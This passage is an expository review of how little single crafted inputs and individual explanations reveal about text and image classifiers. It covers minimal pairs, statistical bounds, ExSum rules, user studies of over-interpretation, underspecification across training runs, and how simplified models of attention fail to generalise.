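| Convolutional network trained on phrases | Negative | Positive |
| Linear classifier using sequences of up to three words | **Positive** | Positive |
| Dynamic convolutional network | **Positive** | Positive |
| Convolutional network trained on sentences | Negative | **Negative** |
| Recursive network using sentence structure | Negative | **Negative** |

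The wrong labels are in bold. Either sentence alone would have made four of the six classifiers look competent, but the pair shows that only two changed their answer when the last word changed. The linear classifier, for example, got "hilarious" right but would have given the same label to "unnerving".

Getting both sentences right is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Strawman could have done so just because "hilarious" tends to appear in good reviews and "unnerving" in bad ones. In another pair, breakers put the word "pain" into a favourable sentence, and Strawman wrongly switched its label to negative. Ettinger and colleagues note that confidence about any one linguistic phenomenon would require several pairs that target it. Later test collections such as CheckList and contrast sets use this idea.

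A counterexample also needs the right label. "I am a gay black woman" is clearly not a rude remark, but "unnerving" could be high praise for an actor in a horror film. Staliūnaitė and Bonfil warn that others might disagree with their judgments, and Ettinger and colleagues found some of the breakers' labels questionable.

Another team of breakers, Mahler, Cheung and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking NLP*, submitted 99 pairs and reported that on average these broke the classifiers 72.6% of the time. Putting "terrific" in ironic quotation marks was especially effective, and both pairs of this kind broke all six classifiers. But the team wrote its pairs to be difficult, so the 72.6% partly reflects the writers' skill. Mahler and colleagues did not test whether the differences between classifiers were statistically significant, partly because they were unsure that their examples represented the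 hard sentences in real reviews. They also had no way to check how natural their sentences sounded.

One of the team's failures shows how little a correct answer can reveal about a classifier. The team changed "This is one of the worst movies of the year" to "This is not one of the worst movies of the year" and judged both versions negative. Every classifier also labeled both negative. The team later wished it had left the pair out, because a classifier could get both right by using the words "worst movies" and ignoring "not".

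### How much a correct answer is worth

Suppose a classifier fails on a share $p$ of the inputs from some source. If we draw $n$ inputs at random and independently, the probability that it gets all of them right is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

With any higher failure rate, a clean run of $n$ inputs would have had less than a 5% chance of happening.

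| Random inputs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | about 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

So one correct answer rules out almost nothing. Even a classifier that fails on 90% of inputs will get a single random input right one time in ten. For larger samples with no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is close to $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications. A surgeon with 100 such operations can be confident only that the complication rate is below about 3%.

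The same reasoning applies to failures. If a classifier fails on every one of $n$ random inputs, the 95% lower bound on its failure rate is $0.05^{1/n}$. This bound is 5% for one failure and about 22% for two. If "I am a gay black woman" had been a comment drawn at random from a website, its score alone would have been evidence that Perspective made such mistakes fairly often.

A crafted input does not provide even these weak bounds, because nobody drew it at random. People who want to expose a classifier's flaws keep trying sentences until it fails on one. If it fails on 1% of the sentences they think of, and the attempts are independent, 299 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one failure. Readers who see only that sentence cannot distinguish this classifier from one that fails half the time. Selection can also hide failures, since someone demonstrating a product will probably choose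 sentences it handles well.

Reporting every attempt would remove this problem but leave another. The formula gives a bound only for inputs from the same source as those tested, and here the source is one person's imagination. Even if a researcher could invent sentences at random, 299 successes would give a bound only for the kind of sentences she tends to invent.

Variants of one sentence also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated sentences. If a classifier gets "I hate the movie" right, it will very likely get "I hate the film" right too, so the second success adds little. The 77,000 template sentences include about 1,500 for each identity term, all built from the same set of phrases. They are good for comparing one term with another, as Dixon and colleagues intended, but would be much less useful for estimating a failure rate on real comments.

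### A few words and the whole language

Psychologists studying language faced a similar problem long before neural text classifiers existed. They would test many participants on a short list of words, then draw conclusions about the whole language. Herbert Clark (1973) argued in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* that their statistics did not justify these conclusions.

*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells a thought experiment that Clark took from an earlier paper by Edmund Coleman. An experimenter wants to know whether people do a task better with nouns than with verbs. She picks some nouns and verbs at random and tests people on them. A second experimenter does the same with different words. Both want to draw conclusions about all nouns and verbs, but they run their statistics as if the chosen words were the only ones of interest.

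Some invented numbers show how serious this can be. Suppose nouns and verbs are equally easy on average, but response times for individual words vary around that average with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. With $k$ words of each kind, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages is

$$50\times\sqrt{2/k}\ \text{milliseconds}.$$

With five nouns and five verbs, this is about 32 milliseconds, even if the experimenter measures every word perfectly. Only testing more words would reduce it. Testing more people makes the experimenter more certain of a difference specific to those ten words, and a second experimenter with ten other words could become equally certain of the opposite.

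A crafted sentence is the extreme case, with one item of each kind. If a fixed classifier always gives the same score to the same text, running the sentence again adds no information. Anyone could have reproduced the difference between 20% and 87% by typing in the same sentences. The uncertainty was about how the classifier would score other sentences, and the later tests reduced it by using many identity terms in many phrases.

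Clark's critics replied that experimenters seldom choose their words at random. Raaijmakers and colleagues, as summarised by Schuurman (2011), argued that careful matching removes much of the problem. For instance, if each noun is matched with a verb that is equally common and equally long, the two lists will differ less by chance. A minimal pair takes matching about as far as it can go, because the two sentences differ in only one word.

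So a minimal pair is very good evidence of what the changed word did in that sentence, but it doesn't show that the word has the same effect elsewhere, and it may well not. Replacing "unnerving" with "hilarious" makes a review of a comedian more favorable, but it would make a review of a horror film's villain less favorable.

Language models add another source of variation, because they can give different answers to the same prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) extends the fixed-effect argument to this case. A researcher who compares two prompts using one answer to each may attribute a chance difference to the wording. Repeating each prompt many times fixes this, but the comparison still covers only two prompts.

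## How often do lessons from a few explanations hold across the test set?

Developers measure a classifier's accuracy on a whole test set because one correct prediction is weak evidence. People who read explanations are often less careful, and may conclude from one or two how the classifier treats every word of a certain kind. Zhou and colleagues built ExSum ("explanation summary") to check such conclusions. The user writes the conclusion as a rule about attribution scores, and the software counts how often the scores in the test set fit it.

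### Turning a lesson into a rule

Their main example is a film-review classifier built on the language model RoBERTa, which labels 95.6% of test sentences correctly. In one positive review, SHAP gives "memorable" a score of 0.48, the highest in the sentence, and "for" a score of −0.02. Scores are scaled so that the most extreme one in the test set is 1 or −1. A reader might well conclude that the classifier relies heavily on very positive words and ignores *stop words*, common words like "for" and "the" that have little meaning of their own.

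An ExSum rule has a condition, which picks out certain words, and a range in which their scores should fall. For the lesson about "memorable", the condition is that a word is more positive than "memorable" according to the dataset's own sentiment ratings, and the range is 0.48 to 1. Three numbers describe the quality of a rule. Let $U$ be a random word from a random review, $e(U)$ its attribution score, $A$ the set of words that meet the condition, and $B$ the range. When the range is the same for all those words,

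$$\text{coverage}=\Pr[U\in A],\quad \text{validity}=\Pr[e(U)\in B\mid U\in A],\quad \text{sharpness}=1-\Pr[e(U)\in B].$$

Coverage is the share of words that the rule applies to, and validity is how often it is right about them. A rule that predicts a range from −1 to 1 is always right, so validity alone would favor vague rules. Sharpness corrects for this by measuring how rarely the rule would be right by chance. It is 1 minus the share of all words whose scores fall in the range.

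The rule about "memorable" covers 1.6% of words and is correct for only 3.1% of them. Its sharpness is 99.8%, meaning that only 0.2% of all words score as high as 0.48. A very positive word is therefore roughly fifteen times as likely as a random word to reach that score. To make the rule correct 90% of the time, Zhou and colleagues had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, which contains 71% of all words. The widened rule shows only that very positive words seldom score clearly below zero. The belief about stop words held more often, but only 64% of them score between −0.05 and 0.05.

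Two things probably explain the 3.1%. The reader noticed "memorable" because it had the highest score in its sentence, and an extreme score is a poor guide to typical ones. SHAP scores also depend on the rest of the sentence. If a review contains several words of praise, they share the credit, as "good" and "beautiful" did in the earlier example, and perhaps none scores very high.

### One, ten and thirty explanations

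Zhou and colleagues then imitated three kinds of reader using simple procedures. A *belief-guided* reader starts with an expectation and adjusts it to the explanations. For stop words, this reader averages the expected range, −0.05 to 0.05, with the observed range. For positive words, the reader expects those with above-average sentiment to have above-average scores. A second reader has no expectations and uses the range of observed scores for each group of words, leaving out the top and bottom 5%. A third makes a separate range for each word seen, extending 0.03 beyond that word's observed scores.

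Each reader received 1, 10 or 30 explanations, and Zhou and colleagues tested the resulting rules on 1,910 other sentences. The table gives average validity over five random selections of explanations, with the chance level in brackets.

| Reader and words | 1 explanation | 10 explanations | 30 explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-guided, positive words | 63% (43%) | 71% (48%) | 66% (44%) |
| Belief-guided, stop words | 58% (47%) | 56% (44%) | 57% (45%) |
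| Range fitted to the data, positive words | 45% (44%) | 75% (68%) | 82% (74%) |
| Range fitted to the data, stop words | 73% (67%) | 84% (75%) | 86% (76%) |
| Separate range for each word | 41% (32%) | 68% (52%) | 78% (61%) |

With a single explanation, the validity of the fitted rule for positive words varied widely across the five selections, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. With ten explanations, the standard deviation fell to 9 points for positive words and was only 3 for stop words. Stop words are much more common, which would explain the difference. Ten 20-word sentences contain about 100 stop words, about 20 of the positive words these rules cover, and about three words more positive than "memorable".

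The survey *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) suggests that accumulating local evidence can gradually give insight into global tendencies. The table supports this only in part. As the number of explanations grew from 1 to 30, the fitted rule for positive words went from holding 45% of the time to 82%, but its chance level also rose, from 44% to 74%, so most of the apparent progress came from wider ranges. The reader learned that the scores vary a lot, which is worth knowing but does not help much in predicting any particular score.

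The belief-guided rules hardly improved with more explanations. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the beliefs were quite wrong and that strong expectations can mislead. This seems a little harsh given the chance levels. With 30 explanations, the belief-guided rule for positive words beat chance by 22 points and the fitted rule beat it by 8, partly because the fitted rule's wide range left less room for improvement. The expectation that positive words get high scores is informative, but anyone who relied on the rule would be wrong a third of the time.

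Separate ranges for each word look fairly good at 30 explanations, but by then there are more than 500 ranges, and similar words have very different ones, so no reader could make sense of the list. The ranges also apply to only about half the words in new sentences, and their validity there is 78%, compared with 100% on the sentences they came from.

Readers with time for only a few explanations could choose them for variety rather than at random. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, proposed *submodular pick*, which selects a small set of explanations that together include as many of the important words as possible. With 30 explanations chosen this way, the separate ranges covered 57% of words, compared with 51% for random selection, but their validity was 73% rather than 78%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the generally lower validity to a shortage of common words in the chosen sentences.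 A varied selection is useful for discovering different kinds of behaviour, but it gives a distorted picture of how common each kind is.

### Nine rules for a film-review classifier

Zhou and colleagues also tried to write the best summary they could. They studied explanations of 300 sentences, wrote nine rules, and used software to adjust their ranges until each rule was right about 90% of the time. This took about three hours.

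| Words | Share of all words | Range of scores | Validity | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negations, such as "not" | 1.2% | −1 to 0.002 | 89.5% | 34.9% |
| Strongly negative adjectives | 3.2% | −1 to −0.06 | 91.6% | 16.5% |
| Other strongly negative words | 1.2% | −1 to −0.01 | 89.9% | 28.6% |
| Strongly positive words | 5.1% | 0.01 to 1 | 91.9% | 60.0% |
| Names of people | 2.4% | −0.06 to 0.1 | 90.9% | 71.6% |
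| Stop words | 47.5% | −0.07 to 0.12 on average | 90.8% | 76.5% |
| Words with no sentiment | 17.1% | −0.15 to 0.15 | 90.0% | 84.4% |
| Weakly positive words | 15.4% | −0.11 to 1 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Weakly negative words | 5.7% | −1 to 0.05 | 91.7% | 68.6% |

On the 1,910 other sentences, the nine rules together covered every word and were right 89.4% of the time, compared with about 74% by chance. Zhou and colleagues call this a crude understanding that misses many subtleties.

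The rules for strongly negative words are informative, but the rule for weakly positive words barely beats chance. Its range extends well below zero because the classifier often treats mild praise as evidence of a negative review. "Hate" would presumably fall under the rule for other strongly negative words, about 90% of which score below −0.01. For this classifier, "hate" is therefore quite likely to push the output towards negative in a film review, though the size of the push is much harder to predict. In general, lessons about the direction of an effect held up better than lessons about its size.

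The rule for stop words showed, unexpectedly, that their SHAP scores lean positive and that they can matter more than words with strong sentiment. SHAP measures a stop word's contribution by hiding it, which leaves an ungrammatical sentence that the classifier rates as more negative.

A second task gave similar results. A classifier built on BERT judged whether two questions had the same meaning, and LIME explained its outputs. Eleven rules were right 90.0% of the time on about 40,000 test examples, against a chance level of 71%. When the classifier judged the questions different, a word that appeared in both got scores within 0.07 of each other about 90% of the time. When it judged them the same, the margin had to be 0.18 to cover the same share. Zhou and colleagues suggest that many of the differing pairs are about unrelated subjects, so removing a word changes little, whereas a match depends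 on every part of both questions. A lesson drawn from one kind of prediction may therefore not hold for the other.

They also tested an automatic summary for this task, which predicts that each word will score close to its average in the sentences studied. Its more than 2,000 rules covered 82.3% of words in new examples and were correct for 84.4% of those, so the handwritten rules did better.

In a smaller experiment on whole sentences instead of words, Zhou and colleagues had a language model rewrite film-review sentences and checked whether the classifier responded as they expected. Replacing a name changed the predicted probability by at most 0.05 in 91.4% of cases, but negating a sentence flipped the prediction in only 30.4%. The language model often negated sentences badly, for example turning "Tailored to entertain!" into "No tails!". Among sentences of six words or fewer, which are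 easier to negate, 56.2% of predictions flipped. Low validity can therefore result from a bad test even when the lesson is right.

ExSum was applied here to only two tasks and two models, and both models are small and old by current standards. People wrote the rules by hand, and a better set might show more regularity in the same scores. Word-level rules may also miss regularities in how words interact. These reservations matter less for the 3.1% and the 64%, which measure only how often two particular lessons held. All the figures are based on attribution scores, though, so they describe the classifier only as accurately as SHAP and LIME do.

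### Do people really generalise from one case?

The readers in the ExSum comparison were procedures, but people can also generalise from a single explanation. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit limit. One explanation showed how the score of an applicant called Alex would change as each feature varied while the others stayed fixed. All nine assumed that the same trends would hold for other applicants.

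The participants reasoned that one model must treat everybody the same way. This would be correct for a generalized additive model, where each feature's effect is independent of the other features. But in a neural network, a higher income might help one applicant and make no difference to another with more debt. When the participants generalized from Alex to other applicants, they assumed, without noticing, that the model was simple.

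Participants also misread the SHAP scores. Four of the nine treated the size and sign of a feature's score as a guide to what would happen if the feature changed, an inference that Bilodeau and colleagues proved unreliable. Seeing several explanations side by side did not reliably correct such mistakes. Some participants thought that agreement between two explanations confirmed a conclusion that neither supported, and others ignored the explanation that did not fit.

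The interviews may exaggerate the problem. The researchers asked participants to answer using only the explanation shown, even when it did not contain the answer, and people in an interview may guess rather than say nothing. In an earlier experiment, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) avoided this by offering "cannot infer from the explanation" as an answer. They showed 200 people four kinds of explanation of a model that predicted disease risk. For each kind, participants judged one statement that the explanation could settle and one that it could not.

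Participants did better on statements that could be judged from the explanations. The two kinds of explanation they understood best were also the ones they most often over-interpreted. One was a bar chart of each feature's overall importance to the model, which does not show whether a higher value, such as a higher body mass index, raises or lowers the risk. The other was a map of how one person's prediction changes with two features, which does not show whether those two matter more than the other five. People who over-interpreted explanations were more confident than those who recognised the limits.

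The models in this experiment were simple enough for every explanation to be exactly right. The mistakes therefore came from what people inferred beyond the explanations, so better attribution methods would not have prevented them.

### Data scientists make similar mistakes

Training in data science helps less than one might hope. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use either SHAP or a tool for generalized additive models on data about people's incomes. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average in the data, which made the model's predictions jump at that age.

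Only four of the 11 participants noticed that something was wrong with age. Another saw the jump and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, although they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. They did better when the question drew attention to the sample size. Eight of the 11 recognised that explanations of 20 misclassified people were not enough to work out how to improve the model.

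Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people with machine learning experience. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score axis on a local explanation chart measured, and another 16.4% were partly accurate. More than half did not understand the axis at all, and many of these thought it showed the model's prediction or the correct label. About two thirds still rated the model favourably for deployment.

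Some respondents saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features looked most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to mention a suspicion, and their deployment ratings did not differ significantly. Respondents who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. The study measured misuse of explanations in general, so it cannot show how much of the misuse came from generalising too far.

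### Feeling that one understands the model

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, measured how well people thought they understood a model and how well they could predict it. They were looking for an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people think they understand how something works, such as a bicycle or a crossbow, until they try to explain it. Psychologists first observed this illusion with everyday devices.

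Participants saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with a model's estimate of default risk and colours showing the SHAP score of each feature. They could load more requests, or invent an applicant and see the prediction. They then described how the model worked, predicted its output in eight test questions, and saw the correct answers. They rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage. Forty people took part with a moderator, and 107 took part online on their own.

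The online group rated their understanding at 4.33 after seeing predictions without explanations, and the explanations raised this to 4.75. The rating was still 4.63 after the test questions, but fell to 3.64 once participants saw the answers. In the moderated group, it fell from 4.60 to 3.73, and much of the drop came when people had to put their understanding into words. In the online group, 72% of participants ended with a lower rating than they gave after exploring the explanations, as did 63% of the moderated group.

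The moderated group got 2.85 of the eight questions right on average and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing, so participants had learned a little. No group took the test without having seen explanations, so the study cannot show how much of this small gain came from SHAP. The ratings may also have fallen partly because participants were disappointed by their poor test results.

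Six participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments suggest how the wrong ideas arose. They looked for unusual cases and remembered them as short stories, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, but missed that another feature, such as gender, also played a part. Some assumed that each feature always pushed the prediction in one direction, and called the model illogical when one did not. The participants found it hard to judge whether an unusual case was an exception or a sign of a general pattern, which they could have learned from a rule's coverage and validity.

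### Telling readers where an explanation stops

A warning might help keep people from using an explanation beyond its scope. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi tested this with 316 people. One group saw explanations with a brief note on what they communicate. A second group could also question a chatbot, which told them when an explanation could not answer their question and why. For a third group, the chatbot also supplied another explanation that could answer it. Everyone later answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot.

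| Explanation | Brief note only | Chatbot explains limits | Chatbot also supplies another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Graphs of how the score changes with each feature | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |

The correct answer to six of the ten questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". Someone who always gave that answer would score 60%, more than either group that had only a brief note. This shows how strongly people tend to over-interpret explanations, but part of the improvement could come from general caution. Caution cannot explain all of it, at least for SHAP, because both chatbot groups also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer. Those groups also spent about 50% longer on the study.

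The result fits the argument for explanation cards, which state what a recommendation does and does not cover. A general disclaimer would probably help less, because the chatbot responded to the particular conclusion each person was trying to draw.

### Looking for a problem nobody has mentioned

People often use explanations to check whether a model relies on a *spurious cue*, a pattern in the training data with no real connection to the task, such as the word "Posting" in the newsgroup messages. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal such cues to people who do not know what to look for.

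They trained image classifiers on pictures to which they had added a cue for one class. For example, they put a hospital's tag on every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. Other cues were stripes and a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to other pictures changed the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time.

Attribution methods highlighted the tag when a picture contained it. But they also tended to highlight it for models that did not rely on it, so a highlighted tag was weak evidence of a problem. The methods had trouble with the blur even when the researchers knew it was there. An attribution map also can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture, and crafted sentences have the same limitation. Someone who tests the newsgroup classifier with sentences about God and the Bible will never see a high score for "Posting", because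 they wouldn't think to include the word.

In the second part of the study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely". Some knew that the classifier might rely on a spurious cue and others did not. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. These are the median ratings for classifiers that did rely on a cue:

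| What participants saw | Not warned about cues | Warned about cues |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for human-chosen concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores clearly rejected the faulty classifiers. The concept method requires someone to name the suspected cue in advance, so it can only confirm a suspicion someone already has. Still, explanations lowered the ratings from 4 to 3, which suggests that they made people somewhat more doubtful. Some of this doubt was indiscriminate, since unwarned participants who saw influential training pictures also gave sound classifiers a 3.

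*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more hopefully that some explanation methods may be effective at detecting unknown cues, and it proposes a way to compare different kinds of method on this task. But a method could do well on this comparison even if a busy engineer would not notice the cue in its explanations.

### The effect of choosing striking examples

Researchers choose which explanations to print in a paper, so readers rarely see a random one. Adebayo and colleagues contrast well-known demonstrations with user studies. In one demonstration, LIME showed that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Such examples make explanations look like an effective way to find spurious cues, but people in user studies often struggle to find those cues. Both can be true because snow is easy to see and readers of a demonstration learn from the text what to look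 for.

None of these studies measured how much the choice of examples contributes to over-reading, but the ExSum figures give a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Only 3.1% of words more positive than "memorable" have a score of 0.48 or higher. An author who looks through 100 such words in unrelated reviews has about a 96% chance of finding at least one that scores that high. Publishing that example would accurately show what happened in one review but greatly exaggerate how much such words usually matter.

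Selecting examples would mislead readers less about the direction of a word's effect. About 92% of strongly positive words raise the output at least slightly, so almost any example would give readers the right idea. The danger is greatest when the author wants to show that one word was almost entirely responsible for the output.

Authors may also prefer explanations that look sensible. Zhou and colleagues note that researchers often cite agreement with human expectations as evidence that an explanation method is correct. Their example is the high scores for "hate" in the work of Li and colleagues. But if a classifier relies on something odd, a faithful explanation should look odd too. Authors who leave out odd explanations as failures of the method may be discarding the best evidence of a fault in the model.

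## Do explanations survive a change of distribution?

The nine ExSum rules were correct for 89.4% of the words in new sentences, but those sentences came from the same collection of film reviews as the ones Zhou and colleagues studied. People who write a sentence by hand are often interested in inputs that the collection lacks. Results on held-out data are weak evidence of how well an explanation will work on those inputs, partly because they are weak evidence of how the model itself will behave on them.

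### A hundred models with the same test score

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the same classifier 100 times on natural language inference, the task of labeling whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Every run started from the same copy of BERT and used the same training examples. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the small final layer that outputs the label.

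On 9,815 held-out examples, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples, and there were 526 examples that every run got wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a set of artificial sentence pairs designed to test whether models rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to treat a sentence as implying any other sentence made from the same words. This often gives the right answer on ordinary pairs, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table shows how often the runs gave the right answer when there was no implication. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

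| Kind of pair | Example | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist. / The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. / The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. / The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

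Someone who tested one passive pair on one run would have seen a failure that all the runs share. With a swapped pair, the result would have depended heavily on which run they tested. A single test doesn't show whether other runs would give the same result.

The differences between runs are partly systematic. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models. That work found that the runs that coped with shared words and the runs that relied on the shortcut lie in separate "basins", regions of possible weights where the training error is low.

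Suppose we test an explanation that is a rule for predicting a model's labels. Two typical runs disagree on only 6.9% of the held-out examples, so the rule's accuracy on the held-out examples can differ by at most 6.9 percentage points between the runs. A rule based on shared words could therefore be about equally accurate for both runs on this test, yet predict one run's labels well on swapped pairs and the other's badly.

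### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. They distinguish this from the more familiar problem illustrated by the newsgroup classifier, where the word "Posting" helped to classify the held-out messages, so almost any well-trained model would have used it. When a procedure is underspecified, a model could do just as well on the held-out data without learning such a shortcut, and something as arbitrary as the random seed determines whether it learns one.

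Their simplest example is an epidemic. A standard model has two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so we can estimate only this difference from early data. For instance, $\beta=0.3$ with $D=10$ gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does $\beta=0.7$ with $D=2$. The two versions fit the early data equally well, but at the peak, the first has about 30% of the population infected at once and the second less than 5%.

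D'Amour and colleagues repeated the BERT experiment with five copies of BERT that differed in the random seed of their original training. They trained each copy 20 times on the inference task. Scores on one of the ordinary test sets again varied little, from 83.4% to 84.4%, and the rank correlation between a model's ordinary score and its score on HANS was only 0.07. Correlations with most other special tests were also low, though they reached about 0.4 for sentences with spelling errors. The small differences in ordinary scores were probably largely due to chance, so they could hardly have predicted much. Even so, a developer who chose the run with the best test score would not reliably get a model that handles swapped sentences.

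Random seeds also affected the social stereotypes in models. D'Amour and colleagues used template sentences about men and women in various jobs to test whether models' judgments of similarity followed the actual share of women in each job. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across 100 models trained in the same way except for the random seed. They conclude that a result on such a test describes one trained model, not its design or training method. The same must hold for a single crafted sentence, as it did for the probes of Perspective.

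Linear models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 of them to predict pressure inside the eye from people's genes. Many genetic variants form clusters that nearly always occur together, so each model used a different variant to represent each cluster. The models did about equally well on British test data but varied much more on people of other backgrounds. This is a practical version of the earlier example of two features that always agree, where the choice between them makes no difference until they disagree.

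Explanations of equally good models can differ too. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, generated synthetic credit scores from a known linear formula and trained five kinds of model on them, all with low error. In the formula, the share of available credit in use mattered slightly more than late payments. SHAP ranked the two features in that order for three of the models and in the opposite order for the other two. The difference is small, but the formula was also very simple.

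### How a rare error becomes a common one

A theorem by Li shows how a change of distribution can expose an error that almost never appeared in the test data. It is easiest to follow when applied to disagreement between an explanation and the model it explains. Let $d(x)$ be 1 if the explanation mispredicts the model's output on input $x$, and 0 otherwise. Let $P$ be the test distribution, $A$ some region of inputs, and $\delta$ the share of test inputs in $A$ on which the explanation and the model disagree.

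Now suppose the inputs change. With probability $1-\lambda$, a new input comes from $P$ as before, and with probability $\lambda$ it comes from the part of $P$ that lies in $A$. The rate of disagreement on the new inputs is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[d]=(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_P[d]+\lambda\delta\;\ge\;\lambda\delta.$$

The inequality holds because disagreement can't be negative, so agreement elsewhere never cancels it out.

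Li's own version measures error against the true labels and gives the slightly weaker bound $\lambda\delta-\varepsilon$. It compares the error of predictions based on the explanation with the error of the true model. The explanation's predictions may happen to be closer to the labels on some inputs, which offsets part of the increase in error, and $\varepsilon$ limits this offset. The $\varepsilon$ term is unnecessary when testing whether an explanation matches the model.

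Suppose that 2% of the reviews in a test set are sarcastic, and that an explanation disagrees with the classifier on half of these and nowhere else. The disagreement on the whole test set is 1%, which most people would consider excellent. If someone writes new sarcastic sentences that resemble the sarcastic reviews in the test set, the disagreement on them is 50%. If these sentences make up a tenth of the new inputs and the rest are a random sample of reviews like those in the test set, the overall disagreement is 5.9%. A small test could miss the problem, since 100 random reviews have about a 37% chance of containing no disagreement.

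By the same arithmetic, if the overall disagreement is $r$ and a region contains a share $w$ of the test inputs, the disagreement within the region is at most $r/w$. For example, if the overall disagreement is 1%, it is at most 5% in a region that holds a fifth of the test inputs, but it could be as high as 100% in a region that holds 1% or less.

Inputs that $P$ never produces are a worse problem, because the test data put no limit on how wrong the explanation could be for them. The theorem does not cover these inputs, since it only gives more weight to inputs that already occur in the test data. However, the theorem only proves that a damaging shift exists, and new inputs might just as well come from regions where the explanation is accurate.

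Li's remedy is to combine many explanations that are about equally good. This may well reduce errors, but the theorem applies to the combined explanation too. If it is still simpler than the model, the two will differ on some inputs, and the difference will show up when the distribution shifts towards those inputs.

### Simplified copies of small language models

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with a common way of studying language models. Researchers often simplify part of a model's internal activity until they can understand it, then treat the simplified version as an account of the original. Friedman and colleagues ran the simplified versions and compared their outputs with those of the original models, first on familiar inputs and then on new kinds of input.

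They simplified the attention mechanism, which lets a language model use information from earlier in the text. Each position in the text has a list of numbers called a query and another called a key. The better a position's query matches an earlier position's key, the more information it takes from there. Friedman and colleagues tried three simplifications:

- *Dimensionality reduction* keeps only the few directions in which the queries and keys vary most.
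- *Clustering* replaces each query and key with the centre of the nearest group of similar ones.
- *One-hot attention* makes each position take information only from its single best match.

They computed the first two from a sample of 1,000 training texts, whereas the third does not depend on any data.

The first models learned sequences of correctly nested brackets, such as "([]){}", with 20 types of bracket and at most ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. The models always predicted the correct closing bracket on familiar patterns of opening and closing, and almost always did on new patterns. They were right about 75% of the time when the nesting was deeper than in training.

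A simplified version of the model that kept only four dimensions of the queries and keys gave nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns its predictions deviated considerably. The original handled these almost perfectly, so someone who relied on the simplified version would have wrongly expected it to fail. A version with one-hot attention closely matched the original on new patterns, but it did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting, so it would have made someone too optimistic about how the model handles such inputs.

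The errors suggest that reducing the dimensions of the queries and keys preserved whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but lost finer differences that the original model used for nesting deeper than ten levels. Odd or even depth was often enough in familiar cases, but an eight-dimensional version did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Its mistakes were similar to the original's at shallow depths but different at greater depths, so it could help explain the model's mistakes in familiar cases but not in new ones.

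Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem in larger models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java functions and tested them on Java with deeper nesting and on three other programming languages. The models have several attention mechanisms, called heads, that work in parallel, and the researchers simplified one head at a time. The simplified models consistently agreed with the originals less often on the other languages than on Java. The worst case was a head that seems to help copy words from earlier in the function. Simplifying it reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages.

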